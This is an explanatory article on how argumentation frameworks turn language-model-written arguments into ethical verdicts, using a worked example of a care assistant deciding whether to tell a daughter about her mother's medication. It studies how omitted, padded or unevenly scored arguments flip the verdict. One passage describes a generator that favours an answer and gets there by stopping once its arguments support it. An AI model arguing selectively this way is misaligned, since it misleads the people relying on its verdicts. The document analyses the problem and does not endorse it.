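# Omission and One-Sidedness in Model-Generated Arguments for Ethical Decisions

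## How does a program turn a model's arguments into an ethical verdict?

An argumentation-based decision system is a program that reaches a verdict by weighing explicit arguments for and against an action. Once the arguments are written, a fixed formal procedure computes which ones to accept, or how strong each one is, and derives the verdict from the result. Computer scientists have studied such procedures since the 1990s, and for most of that time people wrote the arguments by hand. Around 2024, researchers began using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write the arguments and often to grade them too.

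One advantage of a formal procedure is that its verdict can be traced to the arguments it receives, because it uses nothing else. When a language model answers a question and then explains its answer, the explanation may not match whatever produced the answer. But the procedure can run correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the model omitted a decisive consideration or argued better for the side it was already biased towards.

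A *consideration* is a fact or value that counts for or against an action, and an *argument* states one or more considerations. The *argument set* is everything the formal procedure receives for one decision. The *generator* is the model that writes the arguments, and the *scorer* is the model or person that grades the arguments. Often one model does both.

### Attack and acceptance

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the field's basic object, the *argumentation framework*. It consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. The framework leaves out the arguments' wording and internal logic, so it is a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. A *semantics* is a fixed rule for determining from this graph which arguments to accept.

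Whether an argument is accepted depends on whether it is defended. A set of arguments defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of the set attacks B. The most cautious semantics based on defence yields the *grounded extension*. To compute it, the program accepts every argument that has no attacker, then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this second step until it adds nothing new. In symbols, if F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

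Dung's own example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that negotiations are blocked because the other's government refuses to recognise his. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, so the two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which attacks the reply, and the exchange ends. The terrorism charge is accepted in the first round because nothing attacks it. The first speaker's opening argument is accepted in the second round because the charge attacks the reply, which is its only attacker. Dung built the theory around the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and in this example the outcome depends on the last argument. If the other speaker had rebutted the terrorism charge and the rebuttal had gone unanswered, the opening argument would not have been accepted.

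A cautious procedure can also leave a decision-maker without a recommendation. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper of the same name, describes a dispute over treatment. Guidelines support one drug and a recent trial supports another, but experts disagree about whether the trial's evidence is sufficient. The two drug arguments attack each other, as do the two opinions about the evidence, and the opinion that the evidence is insufficient also attacks the argument from the trial. Since every argument has at least one attacker, the grounded extension is empty and the procedure recommends neither drug.

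### Ranking values

Moral disputes often reach this kind of standstill. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon describes two people arguing about income tax, one for the sake of equality and the other for the sake of enterprise. Their arguments conflict, but neither person has a reason to withdraw, because they rank the two values differently. His *value-based argumentation framework* therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and adds the audience's ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Otherwise the attack succeeds, and Bench-Capon says that the attacking argument defeats the other.

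Bench-Capon tests the idea on a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of hers. Bench-Capon sets out six arguments, four that promote life and two that promote property. One is that a person may use another's property to save his own life, another is that whoever infringes property rights must compensate the owner, and a third is that Hal has endangered Carla by using insulin she may need. With all six in the graph, the duty to compensate holds whichever value the audience puts first, so Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it.

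Bench-Capon then supposes that Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, which removes the argument about the danger to her. The outcome now depends on how an audience ranks life and property, and an audience that puts life first accepts that Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. The smaller graph would look the same if Carla did need insulin and whoever drew it had forgotten to include that.

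### Strength by degrees

Many language-model systems grade arguments instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or QBAF, has support arrows as well as attack arrows, and it gives every argument a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any attacks or supports are counted. The semantics then turns base scores into final strengths. One widely used semantics is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to support decisions on "wicked" problems, which have little structure and no single right solution. Rago, Čyras and Toni later adapted it to general graphs of attacks and supports in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*.

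The rule, as Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, state it, has two steps. The first merges all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For strengths v₁ to vₙ on one side the merged strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The second step moves the base score b towards the stronger side. Write a for the merged attack and s for the merged support:

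- if a is greater than s, the final strength is b − b(a − s);
- if s is greater than a, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a);
- if the two are equal, the final strength is b.

Suppose a program that helps an elderly woman at home must decide whether to tell her daughter that the woman has stopped taking her heart medicine. The root of the graph is the claim "tell the daughter", and the program accepts the claim if its final strength is 0.5 or above.

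| Label | Role | Argument | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | claim | Tell her | 0.5 |
| H | supports the root | Telling the daughter protects the mother's health | 0.7 |
| C | attacks the root | Telling the daughter breaks a confidence | 0.6 |
| R | attacks the root | The mother refused permission last week | 0.8 |

H, C and R have no attackers or supporters, so their final strengths equal their base scores. The merged attack is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the support is 0.7. Attack exceeds support by 0.22, so the root's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39, and the verdict is against telling.

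Arguments on the same side accumulate. C and R together attack more strongly than R alone, and each further attacker moves their combined strength part of the remaining distance to 1. Because the root starts at exactly 0.5, the verdict depends only on which side's merged number is larger.

In deeper graphs, the program does the same calculation, starting with the outermost arguments and working inwards. Suppose someone objects to R by pointing out that the mother had a fever when she refused, and the objection gets 0.5. R then falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the merged attack falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the root rises to 0.47. The verdict stays the same even though R, the strongest argument against telling, has lost half its strength.

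### From prompt to verdict

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe a four-stage workflow for systems that combine language models with formal argumentation. The system builds arguments and the relations between them, assesses how acceptable each argument is, applies a formal semantics, and turns the output into a decision. Argumentative LLMs (ArgLLMs), a method Freedman and colleagues introduced, is the easiest example to follow through these stages.

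An ArgLLM first builds a graph of arguments, which the model generates from its own knowledge. The program prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and, separately, for one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no valid and convincing argument for that side. At depth 1, the graph therefore has at most three arguments, including the claim. At depth 2, the program repeats both requests for each first-level argument, which gives up to seven. The method allows wider graphs, but Freedman and colleagues tested only these sizes.

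Other systems draw on outside material at this stage. Qnt-Arg, Han and colleagues' method for debates, has a model write arguments from the perspective of each speaker in a transcript. ArgRAG, an earlier system they use for comparison, builds its graph from retrieved documents.

The size limit can change the verdict on some questions. A depth-1 ArgLLM allows only one attacker, but the care assistant's case has two, C and R. Unless the generator combines them into one argument, it must omit one. If it keeps R, the attack is 0.8 against a support of 0.7, the root ends at 0.45, and the assistant doesn't tell the daughter. If it keeps C, the attack is 0.6, the root ends at 0.55, and the assistant tells her. At depth 2, the generator might bring the refusal back as a supporter of C, but the prompt doesn't guarantee this.

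The second stage is scoring. In the ArgLLM experiments, the program prompted a language model to rate its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that an argument made a compelling case for or against the statement above it. The model was instructed to judge both how well the argument supported or refuted that statement and whether the argument was correct, so one number covers two judgements. Han and colleagues separate them in their strongest configuration for debates, with one score for the argument and another for its bearing on the claim it addresses.

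For an ethical question, the number has to combine even more judgments. R's 0.8 must reflect whether the mother really refused, whether a refusal bears on the choice, and how much her wishes should weigh against her health. Freedman and colleagues wrote their prompts for claims that are true or false, not for recommendations such as "tell her."

The root needs a base score too. It can start at a neutral 0.5, so that the arguments alone decide the result, or the model can score the claim directly. The choice matters in Freedman and colleagues' example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the root must have started at about 0.71, so most of the claim's final score came from its base score rather than from the arguments. A neutral root would have ended at 0.575.

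Formal evaluation, the third stage, is the only one that involves no judgement. DF-QuAD always gives the same output for the same graph and scores, and anyone can check the calculation by hand.

The last stage is usually a threshold. Freedman and colleagues label a claim true if its strength exceeds 0.5, while in Qnt-Arg a strength of exactly 0.5 is enough. The two rules therefore give different verdicts when a neutral root has equally strong arguments for and against it, or when the generator writes no arguments.

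Some systems use no threshold and return the decision to a language model. Qlt-Arg, Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, computes the grounded extension of a set of retrieved passages, marks the passages in it as accepted, and lets a model give the answer. With ten passages per question, the extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. In those cases, the model could not use the marks to decide which passages to prefer.

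### Systems built for ethical questions

Most argumentation systems designed for ethics don't use a language model. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) designed an adviser that combines the moral views of several stakeholders. Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must choose between doing nothing, alerting the parents, and alerting both the parents and the police. The norms come from the family, the manufacturer and the law, and each norm serves values such as responsibility, privacy or legality. The program chains norms and observations into arguments and finds two defensible positions, one for calling the police and one against. When legality is ranked highest, the program selects calling the police under one method of comparing sets of values but keeps both positions under another.

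Writing Jiminy's norms takes people considerable work. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), which builds on Jiminy, reports that norms are often unavailable in a usable form, so whoever wants such a system has to write them by hand. The reasons that create exceptions to a norm can be even harder to find. Arguments from people can also have gaps.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) analyses an elder-care robot, the system most similar to the care assistant. The robot reminds a patient to take medication, warns that it will notify an overseer if the patient refuses, and notifies the overseer if the warning gets no positive response. It compares six possible actions by how far each satisfies or violates seven duties, including minimising harm to the patient and respecting the patient's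 autonomy. An ethicist worked out the duties, and the principle that ranks the actions comes from cases on which ethicists agreed. The program derives its arguments formally from this material.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's standard that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject. In the paper's example, a home agent must decide whether to tell one person that another, perhaps their partner, has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's interest in privacy has a weight of 3 and the other person's interest in autonomy has a weight of 2, so the agent stays silent.

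This framework compares reasons one against one, so the number on each side does not matter. The number does matter in DF-QuAD, where two attackers of strength 0.6 combine to 0.84 and outweigh a single supporter of 0.8. Designers provide the values and rules, and typically the weights. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues mention a language model only as a future way to produce the arguments a situation needs. They also acknowledge that the framework does not discover new values in a scenario, so it covers only the concerns its designers thought of. Their own example leaves aside the health risks of smoking.

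A system can also leave the verdict to the user. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) write rules by hand, compute the rival positions in an ethical conflict, and attach weights to those positions. The user then judges how serious a violation of principle to accept.

In *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the arguments for a clinical decision. One copy of the model proposes a treatment, and another checks the proposal against set questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects or whether alternatives exist. A failed check prompts a new argument that attacks the old one. When the exchange ends, a symbolic solver selects the arguments that can be accepted together.

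One of their cases is a young woman with migraine-like headaches and a tremor who needs a preventive drug. The models proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil, and added two arguments about side effects, both against valproic acid. The solver therefore left propranolol and verapamil as options, with neither preferred. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for tremor, but the graph contained no argument against verapamil based on that fact.

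Hong and colleagues tested the system on questions with an answer key, some from medical examinations and others about published research abstracts. The other tested pipelines also handled tasks with known answers. Freedman and colleagues checked factual claims, some of them medical, with seven mostly small models from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues verified facts and predicted the outcomes of debates and court cases.

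Evidence about pipelines that compute an ethical verdict from model-written arguments is mostly indirect, because experiments that give language models real moral dilemmas tend to measure other things. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), for example, uses 200 ambiguous dilemmas and scores how well a model defends its answer under critical questions, whatever the answer is.

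### Omission and one-sidedness

An *omission* is the absence from the argument set of a consideration that bears on the decision. Suppose the generator writes H and C for the care assistant but leaves out the mother's refusal, R. The root ends at 0.55 and the assistant tells the daughter, whereas with the full set the root ended at 0.39 and the assistant stayed silent. The refusal is a *decisive* consideration for the smaller set, since adding it would change the verdict. Leaving out the breach of confidence, C, is also an omission, but it doesn't produce a wrong verdict. H and R alone put the root at 0.45, and adding C only lowers it further.

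An omission from the argument set is different from what psychologists call *omission bias*, a preference for inaction over action. People show this bias when, for example, they judge harm from keeping silent less severely than equal harm from speaking. An assistant can show it even when the argument set includes every relevant consideration. Leaving a consideration out of the set can push the assistant toward action or inaction. In this example, leaving out the refusal makes the assistant act.

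*One-sidedness* means that one side gets more numerous, fuller or more persuasive arguments than its merits warrant, and it can occur even when nothing is omitted. Suppose the health argument, H, deserves a score of 0.7, but the generator describes it in vivid detail and gives C and R one plain line each. If the scorer then gives H 0.95 and leaves the other scores unchanged, support exceeds the attack of 0.92, the root ends at 0.515, and the assistant tells the daughter. Repetition can have the same effect. Three versions of the health argument, each scored 0.7, combine to 0.973 and raise the root to about 0.53, although all three express the same consideration.

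A model's *lean* is the answer it tends to give when asked directly, before it writes any arguments. A model that leans towards telling the daughter may write the stronger case for telling her, or score that case more generously. But it may still argue both sides evenly, so a lean alone does not show that the argument set is one-sided.

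## Why does formal evaluation not notice a missing argument?

The care assistant might serve two households, the Smiths and the Joneses. The Smith mother has never said whether her daughter may know about the heart medicine. The Jones mother refused permission last week, but the generator left her refusal out of the graph. The program therefore receives the same graph for both families, in which the health argument, H, supports telling the daughter with a score of 0.7 and the confidentiality argument, C, attacks it with a score of 0.6. DF-QuAD returns 0.55 both times, so the assistant tells both daughters. That decision follows from all the relevant arguments in the Smith case, but it is wrong in the Jones case, because the root would have ended at 0.39 with the refusal, R, in the graph.

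A different semantics would not help, because every semantics works only from the graph it receives. It returns the same output for the same graph, so it must treat the two families alike. For the same reason, its formal guarantees cover only what follows from the given arguments and do not imply that those arguments are complete.

### What the theorems cover

Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014) state this assumption openly in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, writing that a framework of Dung's kind "assumes that a set of arguments is given", along with the conflicts between them. According to *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), the evaluation depends only on the attacks. *Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) proves that, under one graded semantics, two graphs with the same pattern of attacks get the same values,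 whatever their arguments are about.

The properties that researchers prove for DF-QuAD are of the same kind. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists monotonicity, balance and duality. Monotonicity means a stronger attacker never raises the strength of the argument it attacks, and a stronger supporter never lowers the strength of the argument it supports. Balance means an argument keeps its base score when its attackers and supporters are equally strong. Duality means attacks lower an argument's strength in the same way that supports raise it. A rule with these properties can treat the arguments in the graph consistently whether there are two or twenty.

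Another property, neutrality, bears more directly on omission. It means that an argument with strength 0 has no effect on the others. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for graphs with weighted arrows, where an arrow with weight 0 changes nothing under DF-QuAD and several other rules. If the generator writes R but the scorer gives it 0, the root ends at 0.55, just as it does without R. Nobody can tell from the final number whether the scorer gave a consideration a strength of 0 or the generator never wrote it.

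Some theorems do require a complete set of arguments. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) discusses a proof that the accepted arguments are consistent with one another. The proof assumes that the framework contains every argument that can be logically constructed. The paper says that if a reasoner can't be relied on to produce all the relevant arguments, the problem lies with the reasoner, and "perfect results cannot be expected". A language model that writes two or six short arguments on request is such a reasoner. Even a program that constructed every possible argument would be limited to the facts it had, so it would miss the refusal if nobody had recorded it.

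### Omission, padding and uneven strength

The generator and scorer can lead the care assistant to the wrong verdict in at least three ways. In each row of the table, the root starts at 0.5 and DF-QuAD calculates correctly.

| Argument set | Merged support | Merged attack | Root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, C and R as first scored | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 | Don't tell |
| Omission: R is missing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Tell |
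| Padding: H appears in three wordings | 0.973 | 0.92 | 0.53 | Tell |
| Uneven strength: C scores 0.3 and R 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Tell |

Even a fairly weak objection would reverse the result in the omission row. Adding a missing attacker with score x would bring the merged attack to 1 − 0.4(1 − x), which exceeds 0.7 when x is above 0.25. R scores 0.8, far above that threshold.

Padding works because DF-QuAD counts every supporter as a separate reason. One paraphrase of H raises the support to 0.91 and the root to 0.495, which is not quite enough to reverse the verdict. A second paraphrase reverses it. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system where several language models discuss a question and a program turns their discussion into graphs. They found that the models often produce paraphrases and near-duplicates, which can drive strengths towards their limit. Their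 program therefore normally drops any new argument that is too similar in meaning to those already in the graph. Such a filter would bring the root in the padded row back to 0.39, but it can't restore R in the omission row because it only chooses among arguments that a model has written.

Uneven strength can come from wording alone. Suppose the generator writes "some people might see this as a private matter" for C and "she would apparently prefer not to involve family" for R. Both considerations are in the graph and would count as covered on a checklist. But a scorer may well give these lines 0.3 and 0.4. The merged attack is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the root ends at 0.56.

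The three faulty results lie within 0.03 of one another, so the final strength doesn't show which fault occurred, or even that one did, since 0.55 is also the correct result for the Smiths. A person who reads the argument set can spot padding and can ask another scorer to check the grades, but a missing argument isn't there to reread or rescore.

Tests that remove arguments don't reveal a missing argument either. Jin and colleagues measure an argument's influence by cutting its arrow, recomputing the root's value, and subtracting the new value from the old one. In the full care graph, this gives H an influence of +0.35, R −0.16 and C −0.06. When R is missing, H still has +0.35, but C now has −0.30. The breach of confidence looks five times as influential as before, and a reader might conclude that confidentiality was the main issue. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the general limit, writing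 that such explanations are "entirely internal" to the graph and don't show whether the decision fits external reality.

### Arguments with no attacker

A semantics that accepts or rejects arguments has the same limit, and the grounded extension gives the simplest example. Suppose H attacks C because a risk to someone's health overrides a confidence, and R attacks H because a patient may decline this protection. Nothing attacks R, so the program accepts it. R defends C by attacking H, so the program accepts C too and the assistant keeps quiet. If the generator leaves out R, nothing attacks H. The program then accepts H in the first round and rejects C, and the assistant tells the daughter.

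The other two standard semantics that Cayrol and colleagues consider would not help, because an argument without an attacker belongs to every extension under those too. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes the grounded semantics as "highly sceptical", but that scepticism applies only to conflicts between arguments in the graph. An unattacked argument still belongs to the grounded extension, even if it has no attacker only because nobody wrote one.

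Liao and colleagues give a proof of this conditional kind for the elder-care robot they analyse. They prove that their argumentation framework is sound and complete, here meaning that it justifies exactly the actions the robot's ethical principle ranks first. The proof takes the duties, the scores for each action, and the principle as given. In one example, a patient has refused medication after a reminder. Warning her and notifying an overseer score the same on six of the seven duties, but a warning violates respect for autonomy to degree 1 and a notification violates it to degree 2. The framework justifies the warning, and the explanation is that the argument for accepting the warning's consequences "has no attacker".

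If the designers had forgotten the duty of autonomy and left it out of both the scores and the principle, warning and notifying would have identical scores and tie for first place. The robot would have no ethical reason to warn the patient before reporting her. The framework would still be sound and complete, because it would justify exactly the two actions that the reduced principle ranks first.

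Adding a ranking of values does not solve the problem. Suppose that in a value-based framework, H promotes health, C promotes privacy and R promotes autonomy. H and C attack each other, as do H and R. The audience ranks autonomy first, health second and privacy third. With R present, R defeats H, because H's attack on R fails against a higher-ranked value, and the assistant keeps quiet. Without R, H defeats C and the assistant tells the daughter. Ranking autonomy first then has no effect, because no argument in the set promotes it.

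Leaving out R changes the verdict under only one of the six possible rankings of the three values, the one that puts autonomy first, health second and privacy third. An audience that puts health first tells the daughter with or without R, and an audience that ranks privacy above health keeps quiet either way. Someone who tested the program with a few other rankings would find nothing wrong.

### Why a fuller argument set can give a worse verdict

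Omissions do not generally matter less as more arguments are added, nor does the verdict generally settle towards the right answer. Suppose we learn that the mother was delirious when she refused, and we add this as argument L, with a score of 0.9, attacking R. R falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The merged attack falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.632, and the root rises to 0.53. The assistant again decides to tell the daughter, as it did before anyone mentioned the refusal. An objection to R needs a score of about 0.69 to reverse the verdict, which is why the milder point about a fever, at 0.5, left it unchanged.

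Suppose that H, C, R and L are all the considerations there are. *Coverage* is the share of this reference list that an argument set contains. With H and C, coverage is 50% and the assistant tells the daughter, which is also the verdict of the complete set. A careful reviewer then finds and adds the refusal, R. Coverage rises to 75%, but the root falls to 0.39 and the verdict is now wrong. R is true and relevant, and the set is better with it, but L, the fact that takes away most of R's force, is still missing. A partial repair can mislead in this way whenever a consideration and the answer to it are found separately.

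The verdict could change again. If the mother had put the same refusal in writing months earlier, when she was well, that would counter L. With a score of 0.8, this argument lowers L to 0.18, which raises R back to about 0.66 and lowers the root to 0.42. Over the four stages, the root's score has been 0.55, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.42.

Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, call this behaviour oscillation. They study sequences of graphs and ask whether an argument's final strength stays on one side of a chosen threshold as the graph changes. In one of their DF-QuAD examples, adding one argument lowers another's strength below the threshold, and adding a further argument raises it back above. They rule out crossings in simple cases, such as when the new arguments neither attack nor support any of the old ones, but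 find general guarantees hard to give beyond those cases.

The care graph is a tree, so every argument affects the root by exactly one path. Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD responds to changes in such trees in a predictable direction: adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and adding one on the other side never raises it. An argument is on the claim's side if its path to the root contains an even number of attacks. L attacks an attacker, so it is on the side of telling. In graphs where an argument reaches the claim by several paths, the direction can change. Ganguly and colleagues give an example in which raising a single argument from 0.1 to 0.5 helps a claim, but raising it further to 0.9 harms the claim.

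Knowing which way a new argument will move a verdict helps someone who wants to correct it, but does not show which verdict is correct. If a reviewer looks only for objections to telling the daughter, each one found will lower the root's strength or leave it unchanged, so the result depends on which side the reviewer searched.

Verdicts that accept or reject arguments can change back and forth in the same way. In Bench-Capon's version of the insulin case where Carla is a pharmacist, whether Hal must compensate her depends on how the audience ranks life and property. Bench-Capon then adds the argument that other diabetics may rely on Carla's stock, and Hal owes compensation under either ranking. When he adds that Carla is well stocked, the answer depends on the ranking again. When he adds that Hal could not have known this, Hal again owes compensation under either ranking. Bench-Capon regards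 this last position as the reasonable one, but he stopped adding arguments there, and a further fact about what Hal knew could reverse it.

He also treats this instability as something a disputant can exploit. A person who dislikes an argument's status "need not concede at this point", he writes, and he gives rules for where to add an argument to change it. For example, an unanswered attack from an argument promoting the same value turns an argument that every audience accepts into one that no audience accepts. Cayrol and colleagues likewise suggest that their results could help an agent choose which arguments to present. They show that, under the grounded semantics, an accepted argument stays accepted unless a chain with an odd number of attacks links the new argument to it. So a generator that favours one answer can reach it without writing anything false, by stopping when the arguments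 presented so far support that answer.

A user can also correct the verdict without finding what is missing. Yin and colleagues present a method that adjusts the weights on a graph's arrows until a chosen argument reaches a desired strength. Suppose a nurse feels that telling Mrs Jones's daughter is wrong but can't say why. If she lowers the weight on H's arrow from 1 to 0.8, the support becomes 0.56 against an attack of 0.6, and the root ends at 0.48. The assistant now correctly keeps quiet, but the graph records that health counts for less, when the real reason to keep quiet is that the mother refused. If the program keeps the new weight, it will also keep quiet in the Smith household, where nobody refused.

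### Proofs, and the case for a visible graph

Leaving out an argument can make a verdict wrong even when the remaining arguments are true and are combined correctly. H and C are both true of the Jones household, and DF-QuAD combines them correctly, but the verdict is still wrong. A valid proof in ordinary deductive logic does not have this problem, because adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If the proof's premises are true, its conclusion is true, however much the proof leaves out.

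The verdict is closer to a proof if we add the premise that the graph includes every consideration that matters and scores them all correctly, because the verdict follows from that premise and the decision rule. The semantics can't verify this premise, because its only input is the graph. Frameworks that mark some arguments as uncertain relax the premise a little, but someone must still think of an argument before marking it as uncertain.

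Defenders of these systems can accept all this and still prefer a graph to a bare answer. Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation of the verdict, and a user can challenge any step of it. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because a fallacious attacking argument had a score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5, the label changed to true. Similarly, if Mrs Jones's nurse reads that the assistant considered only health and confidentiality, she can object that the mother refused. If the assistant had just answered "tell her", the nurse couldn't have known whether it had taken the refusal into account.

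This is an advantage, but it depends on the reader already knowing about the refusal. The mistake in the fallacy example was visible on the screen, but the display may give no hint of an omission. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of Freedman and colleagues' method, displays each argument as a box with its score and colours the attacks red and the supports green. A full two-level tree of seven boxes looks just as complete for a question with twenty relevant considerations as for one with six.

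The graph also accurately represents only the calculation, and does not record how the model chose the arguments. If the mother's refusal was in the prompt but the model left it out of the arguments, the nurse would see the same boxes as if the refusal had never been in the prompt.

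## What do models leave out, and does asking differently recover it?

A set of arguments doesn't show what was left out, so researchers measure omission by comparing what models write with a list from another source. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with opinion essays in *Argument Collapse*. They took 195 debates from "Room for Debate", a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, and 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review. Several invited writers had answered the same question in each debate or forum, typically in about 350 words for the newspaper and 1,150 for the magazine. Five models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) then answered the same questions without web access.

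### The same few arguments

To compare the essays, Kim and colleagues had a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, extract each essay's main argument, the overall claim it defends. The same model then labelled pairs of main arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs. They agreed with each other on whether a pair matched in 90% of cases, and with the model in 93%.

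A main argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Matches are more likely in larger groups, so the researchers calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size, usually five. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, a random sample of five that includes one of them has a 50% chance of excluding the other, so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

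In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the magazine, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models said people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others argued that hygiene standards depend on culture, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred and not a neurosis.

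The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates how little the models vary. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the comparison used only one representative main argument from each model, which left out its less typical answers. The comparison included every human writer, and editors presumably look for people who disagree when they invite writers to a debate. The models' arguments were still reasonable, since 77% of their main arguments matched something a human writer had said, but the models made the same arguments as one another.

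### Asking for variety

Kim and colleagues then asked each model, in a single request, to write as many essays as the debate had human writers, a little over five on average. They told it to vary the central claims, supporting arguments and structure as widely as possible.

The share of unique main arguments rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for Minimax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. Coverage of the human arguments did not rise in proportion. Gemini's essays were far more varied than Claude's, but they recovered only 55% of the distinct human main arguments, compared with 50% for Claude. Much of the added variety came from arguments that no human writer in the debate had made. Some of these may be good, since five or so writers don't exhaust a question, but a model can produce a diverse set of arguments and still omit about half of the ones people raised.

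Pooling the varied essays of all five models raised coverage to 73.9% for the newspaper and 63.1% for the magazine. The pool contained about five times as many essays as any one model wrote, so some of the gain may come from the number of essays rather than the mix of models.

The pool contained 98.1% of the arguments that more than one writer in a debate had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. The missing arguments tended to involve specific examples or narrow proposals. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, no model argued that the industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it unaware of some citizens' needs, or that the visa programme it lobbies for displaces American workers. All five models argued that tech workers moving into government are needed to correct failing services, which no human writer had said.

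### Assigning a viewpoint

In another condition, Kim and colleagues asked each model to write an essay from a human writer's perspective. They supplied the writer's main argument, an anonymised biography and the tone of the original piece. Since the model already had the main argument, this condition tested whether it would find the supporting reasons that people use.

In 16 debates, at least three human writers and all five models arrived at the same main argument. In those debates, 41.0% of the supporting arguments in the human essays were unique, compared with 9.1% for models given only the question and 22.9% for models asked for variety. When one model wrote from the viewpoints of different people, the average was 18.4%. Assigning viewpoints therefore made the supporting arguments more varied, but it did not bring them closer to the human ones. The overlap with human supporting arguments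 was 43.8% without an assigned viewpoint and 42.9% with one.

People also more often cited a particular case, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection, or a particular measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often cited unnamed research or abstract concepts. In the care assistant's case, a generator with this tendency might write "respect her autonomy" instead of mentioning that the mother refused last week. A scorer could reasonably treat the abstract version as a weaker objection.

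### Rare arguments and automatic graders

A rare argument that reaches the argument set must still receive a fair base score. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on 102 debates that contained both shared and unique main arguments. The evaluators included reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer. All six favoured essays with shared arguments. On the human essays, they did so in 59% to 75% of debates, although the 59% figure was not statistically significant.

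When a human and a model made equivalent main arguments, five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in 89% to 100% of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, had no clear preference. None of these evaluators scores arguments for an argumentation system, but a scorer with the same preference would undo part of the benefit of asking for variety.

Kim and colleagues note that they measured the variety of the arguments, not their quality, and that their results for public debates may not carry over to other fields. Old debates may also have been in the models' training data, but the pattern was similar on six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026, each too recent for at least one model to have seen. In those forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models', and asking the models for variety recovered 53.8% of the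 human main arguments.

### Philosophers' checklists

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on moral dilemmas, which are closer than an essay on visa policy to a decision about one patient or one household. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system must act. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria for judging whether someone has reasoned well about the case. Each criterion was supposed to cover a single aspect, and the whole list all the important considerations.

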